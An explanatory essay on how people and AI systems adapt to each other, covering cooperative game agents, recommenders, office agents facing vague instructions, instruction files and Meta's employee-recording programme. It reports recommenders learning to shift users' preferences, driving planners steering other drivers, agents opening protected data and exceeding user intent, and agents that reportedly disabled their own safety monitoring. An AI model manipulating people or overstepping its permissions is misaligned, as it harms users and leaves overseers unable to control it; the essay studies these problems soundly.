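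Games with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues attributed the gains to the agent adapting to how the human played. With a self-play agent, the human has to do more of the adapting, by learning the agent's habits and fitting in with them, or accept a lower score.

Collecting human games for every task would be expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, used a varied set of artificial partners instead. They trained several agents by self-play and saved copies at different stages of training, so the set included beginners as well as experts. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. The new agent could not assume that every partner had the same habits, and people strongly preferred it to the alternatives.

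Varied practice partners help an agent only if they differ in the things that people care about. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup, so all the practice partners make onion soup, though with different habits. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it, because it has trained with partners of different skill levels but not different tastes.

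Later researchers have looked for more useful variety in training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained partners to have different habits. In one kitchen, 25 people's average score with the resulting agent was higher than the average score with an expert human partner. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) generates simulated partners and concentrates on those the agent works poorly with. In *CooT* (2025), the agent learns to adjust to an unfamiliar partner from their interaction.

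Most of this research kept the kitchen the same in training and testing. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partner and the kitchen. They first trained a set of partners across many computer-generated kitchens, and these partners developed different habits. For example, when holding an onion just below one of the pots, some usually went to use that pot and others usually moved left. The final agent learned to work with all of them in constantly changing kitchens.

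The agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. To do this well, it had to predict its partner's next move, so the exercise pushed it towards the mutual predictability Klein and colleagues had called for. When Zhang and colleagues removed the exercise, the agent did worse with unfamiliar partners.

They then had 73 people play with this agent and five others in two kitchens. The new agent earned the highest scores despite never having practised in either kitchen, and players rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. With AI partners in 100 other new kitchens, methods that had trained in a single kitchen failed. This is good evidence that better training can shift some of the work of adapting from the person to the machine. But a team's score does not show how much of the adapting the person did. Each person also played only a short game with each agent,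 so the study does not show whether people would keep their own cooking habits after a month with the same partner.

### Who adapts in published research

Few researchers have followed both people and machines for that long. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works and recorded who adapted to whom.

| Who adapted | Works |
|---|---|
| AI adapted to people | 8 |
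| People adapted to AI | 12 |
| Both adapted | 7 |
| Neither (single-use designs) | 23 |

Among the 27 works in which people or AI adapted, people did so in 19 and AI in 15. These numbers don't show how often each happens in practice, because Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover a range of methods, not to be a representative sample. A more serious limitation is that only 11 of the 50 works observed people beyond a single episode. Short studies can show whether someone adjusts to a machine, but not whether they lose a skill or become careless over the following year.

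It can be hard to tell a good adaptation from a bad one. Moghaddam and Alipour describe a factory worker who no longer looks up when a robot approaches. She may have learned that it reliably keeps its distance, or she may have become complacent. Her behaviour looks the same in both cases until the robot does something unusual.

They also warn that repeated exposure to AI advice can erode the distinctive knowledge that made a person useful alongside the machine. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each catch 80% of tumours, and their errors are independent. Together they catch 96%. If the doctor gradually learns to look only for what the system looks for, the doctor becomes easier for the system to predict, but together they now catch only 80%.

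### Influence that nobody agreed to

A machine that can predict how people will respond can also choose its actions to get a particular response. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built this into a driving model. Write r for the automated car's planned movement and h(r) for the human driver's best response to it. The car chooses

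r* = the r that maximises R(r, h(r))

Here R measures how good the outcome is for the car. Like the cooperative planner in the cafeteria, the car's planner accounts for the other person's reaction, which the researchers predicted with a model learned from human driving.

The planner generated several manoeuvres to influence the driver. The planner's car merged in front of the human's car to slow the driver down. It blocked two lanes so that the driver would move to a third. At a junction, it reversed slightly to encourage the driver to go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres as signals, and they tended to work as intended in a driving simulator.

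Human drivers do all of this to each other, and reversing is quite considerate. Cutting in to slow somebody down is different because it delays the other driver, who has no say. An automated car could be programmed to count the other driver's delay as well as its own, which would rule out some of these manoeuvres but not reversing. The techniques for making machines readable raise a similar problem. Dragan's thesis extends the mathematics of legible motion to deception, since a robot that can calculate which movement reveals its goal can also calculate which one hides it.

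Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that software rewarded for getting clicks can get more of them by slowly changing its users' preferences so that they become more predictable. Suppose a woman wants to read about politics on half of all days and sport on the other half, and a recommender can show her only one article a day. If it can't predict which she wants, it gets a click half the time. If months of political articles lead her to want politics on 90% of days, it can get a click 90% of the time by showing her politics every day, without becoming any better at predicting which topic she wants on a given day.

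This requires that what the system shows her can change her tastes, and that its training rewards clicks that come much later. A system trained only to get the next click has no direct incentive to change her tastes, though it might do so by accident.

Micah Carroll, who also led the 2019 cooking experiments, tested part of this argument with Russell and others in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They simulated users whose tastes changed according to what they saw. Recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement learned to shift those tastes. When the researchers penalised shifts outside a range they considered safe, the recommenders could avoid this manipulation and still keep users engaged. Because the researchers wrote the rules by which the users' tastes changed, the experiment shows that a system can learn to manipulate people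 if they are susceptible, but not how susceptible real people are.

There is some evidence that AI can influence real people's opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The suggestions affected the opinions they expressed, both in their writing and in a survey afterwards. But the researchers chose the slant, so the assistant had not learned to influence people to earn a reward. The study also did not test whether the change lasted or made the writers more predictable.

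Russell's full argument is about a system that makes real people easier to predict over a long period as it pursues its reward. Neither experiment tested that. A company with a large service could test it by giving a random group of consenting users a version that doesn't learn from their behaviour. If everyone else's choices steadily narrowed while that group's stayed varied, the company would have good reason to think its system was changing people, not just learning their preferences.

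## Workplace agents that cope with unclear instructions

People in an office are unpredictable mainly in what they ask for. Suppose a manager tells an AI agent to tidy up the client list before Friday's mailing. She might want it to merge duplicate entries, or to delete clients who have stopped buying. On Wednesday she adds that the mailing is only for clients in Britain, and on Thursday she decides to include Ireland. The head of sales tells the agent to keep clients with unpaid bills on the list, while the head of finance tells it to remove them. Nobody mentions that one client has asked never to get another mass email, because everyone in the office already knows.

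An experienced assistant would handle most of this easily. If an agent can't, the manager has to write longer instructions or fix the results.

### The agent's options

The least disruptive option is to infer the answer from information the agent already has. If the last three mailings left out clients with unpaid bills, this one probably should too. Checking old mailings doesn't take up anyone's time, but the agent will get it wrong if this mailing is an exception.

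If the records don't show what the manager meant, the agent can ask. It can also choose an action that is easy to undo, such as archiving lapsed clients instead of deleting them. If that was wrong, the manager can restore them in a minute.

Sending the mailing is different, because nobody can take back an email that clients have read. Before that step, the agent should show the manager the final list and wait for her approval. Checking a specific list is easier than answering a general question, and she may spot the client who didn't want to be on it.

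The agent can also stop. If the heads of sales and finance have given contradictory orders and neither replies, it should leave the mailing unsent and tell them both why. That is usually safer than choosing between them, but if the mailing announces a sale that starts on Friday, it will be useless by Monday.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Whether to ask depends on the chance of a mistake, its cost and the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

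p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the burden of asking. Suppose a wrong guess would waste 60 minutes and a question takes 3 minutes of the manager's time. The break-even point is then a p of 5%. If p is 15%, going ahead wastes 9 minutes on average, so the agent should ask, but if p is 2%, the average is only 1.2 minutes and the agent should go ahead.

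The answer also depends on how easily someone can undo the mistake. If archiving the clients instead of deleting them cuts the time lost from 60 minutes to 10, even a 15% chance of error wastes only 1.5 minutes on average, so a 3-minute question is no longer worth asking. With a 2% chance of error, the same question is worth asking only if the mistake would waste more than two and a half hours. An email to thousands of the wrong people could easily waste that much time.

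The rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. In the rule, c covers more than the time it takes to type a reply. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of asking: the person has to switch attention, the work waits for an answer, and too many questions erode trust in the agent. The hardest number to get right is p, the chance of error. An agent that estimates p at 2% when it is really 15% will go ahead without asking, which saves 3 minutes but loses 9 on average.

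A question is also less useful if the agent asks it late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes during a long task. Answers about the goal lost nearly all their value by 10% of the way through the task, while answers about which inputs to use stayed useful until about halfway. Asking after the midpoint gave worse results than never asking. An agent should therefore find out what "tidy up" means before it starts, but can wait a little before asking which spreadsheet is current.

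### Details that arrive over several messages

Most office agents run on large language models, which do noticeably worse when people explain a task bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this by splitting about 600 complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one example, a user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names two artists one at a time, and only later says how many minutes each should get. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. The study covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents.

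When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores fell by an average of 39% compared with receiving it all at once. Models that received all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as well as they did with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. The models' best results fell by only about 15%, but the gap between their good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. A manager who gets a good result from a drawn-out conversation therefore can't count on getting another.

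Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Repeating the whole request at the end of the conversation only partly helped. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the user gave the details gradually, 77 when the user then restated all of them, and 91 when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. The earlier exchange therefore still lowered its score after the details were restated.

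Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards and found a drop of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the test on five models. They scored only the final answer, whereas Laban's team gave credit for the best answer at any point in the conversation.

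| Model | Points lost (out of 100) when details arrive gradually |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

OpenAI's models have improved on this measure since GPT-4o came out in 2024, but GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is still more than two-thirds of GPT-4o's. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that letting the assistant look up documents doesn't remove the problem either.

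Li and colleagues also tested whether the models' own earlier replies were causing the problem. They replaced those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had each model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. It helped a lot when the model had to issue software commands but made results worse when it had to write code, perhaps because a half-finished program is worth keeping. Erasing an agent's early guesses is therefore not a good general remedy.

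Changes of mind are harder to handle than late details, because the agent has to drop something it was told. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents partway through 165 web tasks, such as shopping or managing a code project, to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a condition. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six models, completed 55% of the tasks when it was told of an added requirement and 13% when it wasn't. It completed just over half when it was told of a correction and almost none when it wasn't.

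So the agent clearly used the new information. But Zou and colleagues don't compare this with giving the full request at the start, so the 55% doesn't show how much harm the interruption did. Their interruptions also never invalidated work the agent had already done. The agent would face a harder problem if a manager dropped Ireland from the mailing after it had emailed the Irish clients.

### Instructions with something missing

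*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a missing detail is never supplied. It used 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or preparing a report from access logs, with six incomplete versions of each. In each version, the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the rules (limits on what the agent may open or change) were either ambiguous or missing.

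They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded only if it finished the task and followed the rules in the complete version, even if it had never seen them. The last column shows the estimated results if somebody had answered the agents' questions.

| Instructions | Finished | Kept to the rules | Succeeded | Succeeded if questions answered (estimate) |
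|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The raw success rates are a little unfair to the agents, because nobody replied to their questions and an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal usually counted as a failure. The estimate corrects for this by giving every run that asked a question the average result that the same model and harness achieved on that task with complete instructions. Success is still below 37%, mostly because the agents rarely asked. They asked in about 10% of incomplete tasks in three of the harnesses, but the same models asked in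 27% in the fourth, NullClaw, so how often an agent asks depends partly on the software around the model.

Good performance with complete instructions was a poor guide to performance with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models ranked highest when the instructions were complete and lowest on average when they weren't. Agents were also inconsistent. With the Codex harness, they succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36% of the tasks with incomplete instructions, but all three times on only 10%.

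Pu and colleagues removed details from office, coding and tool-use tasks to make 285 incomplete versions. Agents could question a language model that played the user and knew the missing details. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 could solve every complete version within three attempts. With two details missing, it solved 39% when it couldn't ask questions and 81% when it could. GPT-5.2 went from 40% to 77%. Agents can therefore recover much of what they lose if they ask and get a quick, correct answer.

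Vague wording can be more dangerous than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues found that a phrase such as "the file" often led agents to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas they were more likely to notice when a detail was missing. The figures from Huang and colleagues fit this. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one when nobody answered their questions, but they are estimated to do worse with the ambiguous goal when someone does.

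Unstated exceptions are harder still, because nothing in the request looks incomplete. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains 205 scenarios built around such exceptions. In one, a user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but obviously doesn't mean active projects or files without a backup. In another, the agent has to forward a new supplier an email thread that contains internal comments about pricing.

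The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios. This result overstates how often agents fail in ordinary work, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model had failed. They also made sure that an agent could discover each exception without interrupting the user, for example by checking the backup status before deleting anything.

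### Reading too much into a request

An agent that is good at filling gaps in instructions may also assume permissions that nobody gave it. When Huang and colleagues left out the rules, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke the unstated rules in 95% of runs. In one scheduling task, the full instructions forbade the agent to open certain protected information, and the shortened ones didn't mention it. The agent can hardly be blamed for breaking a rule it never saw, but that doesn't help the people whose information it opened. A new employee would probably have hesitated before opening somebody's private profile.

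Answering the agents' questions would have raised success only from zero to about 3% here. An agent asks when it can't see how to proceed, and a missing prohibition doesn't stop it from proceeding. For the same reason, it may well set p close to zero in the rule for asking, in which case the rule won't protect anyone.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes a similar problem with software operations. Given harmless but vague instructions, coding agents across different models and agent software acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the user intended. OpenAI reported that its agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

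The best protection is probably to limit what the agent can do. If its account can't open protected records or delete the only copy of a file, its interpretation of a request matters much less. The agent should also treat missing instructions differently depending on the step. It can choose a report's font without being told, but it should assume that it may not switch off a security alert unless someone has said it can.

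### Simulated customers and real ones

Most of these experiments used simulated people, and so do the standard tests of customer-service agents. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes one of the best known, τ-bench, which has 115 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 50 airline tasks, such as changing a booking. A language model plays the customer, following a written brief. The agent talks to this customer, looks things up in a database and must apply the company's policies. The agent passes if the database ends up in exactly the right state and its replies include all the information the customer needed.

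τ-bench also introduced a stricter score that counts a task only if the agent succeeds every time it tries. If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed three times running only 51% of the time. Huang and colleagues list later tests that add other things a real user might need. AppWorld-UL, for example, checks whether an agent asks for approval and whether it admits that a task is impossible.

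Simulated customers make it cheap to run thousands of test conversations, but they are probably easier to deal with than real ones. A simulated customer has the whole brief from the start and can consult it at any time. Real customers forget their order number, answer a different question, or stop replying halfway through. They may also not know what they want until they see the options. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests.

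*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with people on all 165 τ-bench tasks, keeping the agent and scoring the same, to measure how differently people behave from the simulation. It also notes that later audits found faults in some of the tasks and in the scoring, so an agent's τ-bench score can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the customer.

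Laban and colleagues think their simulation understates the problem, because their simulated user never wandered off the subject and always supplied enough information by the end. That is plausible, but a real person could also correct the agent, which the simulated one didn't do. A manager who sees the agent working on the wrong list will usually tell it so, and that might stop an early mistake from spoiling the rest of the conversation.

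### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything is tiresome in a different way. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions and Gemini models too few. Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions a day for a manager. Its guess has a 15% chance of being wrong on five of them and a 2% chance on the other 35. As before, a mistake takes up 60 minutes and a question takes up 3.

| Policy | Minutes spent on questions | Average minutes lost to mistakes | Total |
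|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 87 | 87 |
| Always ask | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Ask about the five doubtful decisions | 15 | 42 | 57 |

An agent that always asks takes more of the manager's time than one that never asks. The table also favors the agent that always asks, because its figures assume that she reads every question properly. Someone who has to approve 40 steps a day, nearly all of them fine, may start approving them without looking. The questions then still take some of her time but prevent hardly any mistakes. Airline pilots' representatives had the same worry about drone alerts in the cockpit.

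How quickly this happens with office agents is much less certain. Pu and colleagues list lost trust as a drawback of asking questions, but their user was a language model, which can't tire of questions. To measure fatigue, researchers would need to follow real employees for weeks and count how many of the agent's mistakes they still catch.

People's immediate reactions may not be a good guide either. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, argue that requests for clarification can improve the work in the long run even if people dislike them at first. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it points to a risk. If a company trains its agent on users' ratings of each reply, and users mark it down for asking questions, the agent will learn to guess instead of asking.

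An agent can reduce the burden by grouping its minor doubts. In the example, it could ask about the five doubtful decisions straight away and list its other 35 assumptions in a note at the end of the day. If the manager spends 5 minutes on the note and it prevents half of the remaining 42 minutes of losses, she saves 16 minutes overall. This works only for decisions she can still reverse when she reads the note.

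## Making work readable to AI agents

An office can spare its AI agents a lot of guessing by giving them access to a written record of what people know and decide. If a client has asked never to get another mass email, that is a problem for an agent only because nobody wrote her request down. Once somebody ticks a box on her record, the agent will leave her off the list without having to ask, and so will a new temp. Keeping such records makes the work more legible, and when an employer insists on them, they become a legibility requirement.

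The main ways of doing this ask quite different things of people.

| Form | What the agent receives | What the worker does differently |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Standing rules to read before each task | Writes the rules and keeps them current |
| Written procedure | The steps of a recurring job, with its exceptions | Describes the job in full and reports any change |
| Open channel | Decisions and the discussion behind them | Stops settling things by phone or private message |
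| Recorded meeting | A transcript | Speaks on the record and says aloud what the group chose |
| Captured screen activity | Examples of clicks, typing and screens | Works under observation |

Written procedures are much older than AI, but an agent needs them to be more accurate. Someone who has handled refunds for years knows to skip step four because it stopped applying when the company changed banks, but an agent will carry it out.

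In open channels, it is hard to tell what people finally decided. An agent that searches the channel may find the manager's message limiting the mailing to Britain but miss the later one adding Ireland, so somebody has to mark the final decision.

Meetings are even harder to read. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute produces about 9,000 words, and the decision may be one sentence, such as "let's go with the second one". The people in the room were looking at a slide, but the transcript doesn't include it.

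Screen recordings are mainly useful for training. Developers can use many of them to teach an agent how people operate software, but the agent doesn't use them to look up what a particular employee did.

Writing something down saves time only if the agent needs it often enough. Suppose a rule takes 20 minutes to write and 5 minutes a month to keep current, and without it the agent would ask a question that takes 3 minutes to answer. If the question comes up ten times a month, the rule saves 25 minutes a month and makes up for the time spent writing it within the first month. If it comes up once a month, keeping the rule current takes longer than answering the question.

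### OpenAI's code repository

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI arranged a whole project around its agents. The team built an internal software product without writing any code by hand. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote the program, its tests and its documentation, while three engineers, later seven, told it what to do. After five months the project contained about a million lines of code. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

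Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo blames on the agent's surroundings rather than its ability. Codex could use only what it could open while working, so it had no access to designs that engineers had agreed on in Slack, in a Google document or in conversation. The team therefore moved more and more of this knowledge into text files in the repository, including design documents and plans with decision logs. It also let Codex run the product and read its error logs, so engineers no longer had to describe faults to it.

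The engineers first put all their guidance in one large instruction file. The file took up some of the limited text that the model can work with at once, leaving less room for the task. It also made every rule look equally important, soon went out of date and was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that lists where Codex can find the rest of the guidance. Automated checks now look for missing links and outdated pages, and another agent regularly searches for documents that no longer match the code.

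The team also made the code more predictable. Automated checks enforce naming conventions, file size limits and rules about which parts of the program may depend on which others. When an engineer objects to something in a review, the objection can become a written rule or another check. Lopopolo concedes that human programmers might find such rules pedantic, and that the code doesn't always suit human taste. The engineers spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until they wrote down their principles and had agents do most of the cleaning.

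The tenfold speed-up is OpenAI's own estimate for a product it sells, Codex, and the team had no comparison group. The team also started with an empty repository in August 2025, so it could put every record in the right place from the beginning. An insurer whose procedures sit in 20 years of email would have a much bigger job. Lopopolo warns against assuming the results will carry over to other projects without similar investment, and says the team does not know how well the code will stay coherent over several years.

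### Tests of instruction files

The file that OpenAI's team shortened, AGENTS.md, is a text file of instructions that a coding agent loads when it starts work. It usually describes how the project is organised, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 open-source projects have such a file, and AI companies recommend them.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They collected 138 programming tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such a file, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established benchmark, whose projects had none. Four models tried each task without a file and with an AI-generated one. They also tried the 138 new tasks with the developers' file. A task counted as solved if the resulting code passed its tests.

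The AI-generated files slightly lowered the average success rate, by 0.5% on the SWE-bench tasks and 2% on the new ones. The developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant. If the developers' files had no effect, a difference of at least 2.4% would still occur about one time in five. But the developers' files did significantly better than the AI-generated ones.

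Both kinds of file made the agents more expensive to run. The table shows the average cost of one of the 138 tasks.

| Model | No file | AI-generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | $1.15 | $1.33 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | $0.38 | $0.57 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 Mini | $0.18 | $0.20 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | $0.13 | $0.15 | $0.15 |

Averaged across the four models, that is an increase of 23% for the AI-generated files and 19% for the developers' files.

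The agents acted on the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and hardly ever otherwise. With a file present they also ran more tests and read more of the project, which cost money but rarely turned a failure into a success. Agents took about as many steps to reach the first relevant file with a description of how the project was organised as without one, and GPT-5.1 Mini took more, partly because it kept opening an instruction file it had already loaded.

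These results are a good reason not to expect an instruction file to make an agent more capable, but they probably understate how useful the files are. Passing the tests shows that code works, not that it follows its maintainers' conventions, and a company may be happy to pay a few cents more for code that does. Gloaguen and colleagues also found many of the original task descriptions too vague to test, so they had a model rewrite them in detail, which gave the agents a much clearer request than the manager's "tidy up the client list". A file of standing rules might help more when the request leaves something out, because agents often fail to ask about it.

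The extra cost may also depend on how the agent gets the information. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which instruction files made Codex agents more efficient, but objects that the study did not control for how the agents received the files. An agent can load the whole file at the start, or get a hint about where to look and open only the pages it needs. OpenAI's team chose something close to the second approach.

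Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that people write the file themselves and include only what the project's ordinary documentation leaves out. This partly agrees with Lopopolo, whose team also ended up with a short file, although Codex wrote the first version. They disagree about length, since Gloaguen and colleagues found that longer files did no worse. But the longest developer-written file in their tests had about 2,000 words, so they didn't test anything like the enormous manual that Lopopolo warns against.

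### Records that help colleagues

The best argument for making work readable to agents is that people need the same information, so the office gains better records even if the agent turns out to be useless. Lopopolo compares an agent that can't find a Slack discussion with an employee who joins three months after it. A written decision also helps a colleague who works in another time zone or is back from parental leave.

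Gloaguen and colleagues' recommendation partly supports this. If a separate file for agents should contain only what the ordinary documentation lacks, then good documentation for people already contains much of what agents need.

But records written for agents can become harder for people to use. A new employee can't follow 40 cross-linked pages in a few seconds, as an agent can. OpenAI's team judges its code partly by whether future runs of Codex can read it. That is reasonable when Codex does all the programming, but it would be a bad standard for an office where people still do most of the work. A simple check is to give the records to a new colleague and see whether she can do the job from them.

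### Knowledge that people can't write down

Some of what people in an office know is unwritten only because nobody has got round to writing it down, such as the client's dislike of mass email. Other knowledge is much harder to put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced account manager may realise from a pause on the phone that a client is about to leave. If asked for the rule, she may say "they went quiet", but clients go quiet for many reasons, and she can't say how she tells those reasons apart.

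*Harness Engineering* is a commentary on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, with nearly the same title as Lopopolo's article. It argues that written guides and automatic checks try to make a developer's experience explicit, but "they can only go so far". It recommends directing people's attention to where it matters most instead of trying to remove the need for it.

Turning review comments into rules, as OpenAI's team does, works well for preferences that a program can check, such as the length of a file. It works less well for a judgement such as "this will confuse customers". An employee who has to turn that judgement into a rule may write one that is simple and wrong, and the agent will then apply it everywhere.

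Recording people at work seems to solve only part of this problem. A model could learn from thousands of examples what no employee can put into words, but the recordings leave out a lot. If a manager holds back an invoice every Monday because the client's bookkeeper works only from Tuesday, a recording of her screen shows that she waited, but not why. A model might learn the pattern from enough examples, but it could just as well learn to delay everybody's invoices. The recording would also miss the pause on the phone.

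### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta tried to gather such examples from its own staff. On 20 April 2026 its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees in a memo that the company would collect more internal data. He described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while people direct them, review the results and help them improve. The next day, a research scientist announced the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on US employees' work computers and take occasional screenshots.

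The company's reason was that its models were bad at simple computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carried Reuters' report on the memos, Meta told employees in the announcement they could help "simply by doing their daily work". A spokesperson promised that Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance, and that safeguards would protect sensitive content.

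Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that when employees asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. Employees also asked what would happen to health or financial information, since the software could record them using Gmail. Bosworth suggested that anyone concerned might do best not to check personal email on a work computer. So MCI required people to change their behaviour, though Meta had presented it as requiring only their normal work.

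Meta's MCI software covered more than 200 applications and websites. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* says that internal documents reviewed by Reuters listed emails, chat messages, browsing history and copied text among the things it might capture. Platformer had reported that European privacy and labour law prevented Meta from using MCI in Europe, but The Next Web later reported that the company was collecting substantially more data on its EU employees than it had publicly acknowledged. Meta could do this without installing the software in Europe, because an American employee's screen may show messages from a colleague in Dublin.

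On 12 May, Meta employees put up flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition against MCI (Bansal, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, 2026). The flyers called it an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). Meta was about to cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, so employees had some reason to suspect that they were training their replacements. At a staff meeting that month, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended the programme, saying that models learn from "watching really smart people do things" and denying that anyone was using the data for surveillance.

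By June the petition had more than 1,500 signatures, and Meta made some concessions. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash* (Tolomia, 2026) listed who could get a full exemption: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who couldn't easily keep a laptop plugged in, since the software had been draining batteries.

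A pause button protects only the private information that a person expects to appear on screen. An employee can pause the recording before opening her tax return, but she cannot anticipate a colleague's message about his illness. The colleague cannot tell whether she has paused the recording.

Later that month an employee filed a security complaint after discovering that data from MCI was open to Meta's entire workforce. Quartz (2026) reported that the data included transcriptions, private conversations and performance-related data, and that one employee said it also included personal tax and medical records. Meta rated the exposure 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, where 0 is the most serious. The company suspended the programme while it investigated and said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data.

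MCI was still suspended in mid-September, when the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. Meta said it had not cancelled the programme permanently and that taking part would be optional if it came back, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026). The company had not said how it had used the recordings or whether it had trained any model on them.

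Meta's reason for wanting the data was plausible, because a model that struggles with dropdown menus could well learn from examples of people using them. But Meta has published nothing to show that the recordings improved its agents. It could also have collected much of what it wanted with far less intrusion by paying volunteers to do ordinary tasks with invented data. Those recordings would have taught a model to use a menu, though not how Meta's engineers do their jobs, which seems to be what Zuckerberg wanted the models to learn from.

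The promise not to use the data for performance reviews also protected employees less than it seemed to. An employer can make such a promise sincerely and still lose control of the data, and a manager who has read an employee's private conversation can't easily forget it when writing their review.

### How people behave when someone is watching

Recording people can change the behaviour that the employer wants to record. In 2012, Ethan Bernstein of Harvard Business School described an example from a Chinese mobile-phone factory, where an open layout let managers watch every production line. Researchers who worked on the lines found that the workers had invented faster methods but went back to the official ones when a manager came near, because that was easier than explaining the new ones. When Bernstein put curtains around some of the lines, their output rose by 10% to 15%.

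If office workers react the same way, a company that records them will see the official method and miss the better one. The effect could be weaker, because silent software may be easier to forget than a manager standing nearby. But people who think an unusual shortcut might get them into trouble have a good reason not to use it while their screen is being recorded.

Monitoring doesn't seem to improve performance in general either. In 2022 Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined results from 94 samples of electronically monitored workers and found no evidence that it did, but they did find a small increase in stress. Workers took monitoring better when employers were open about it and made it less invasive. Most of this research concerns monitoring of performance, which Meta said it wasn't doing. Whether that makes a difference presumably depends on whether employees believe Meta.

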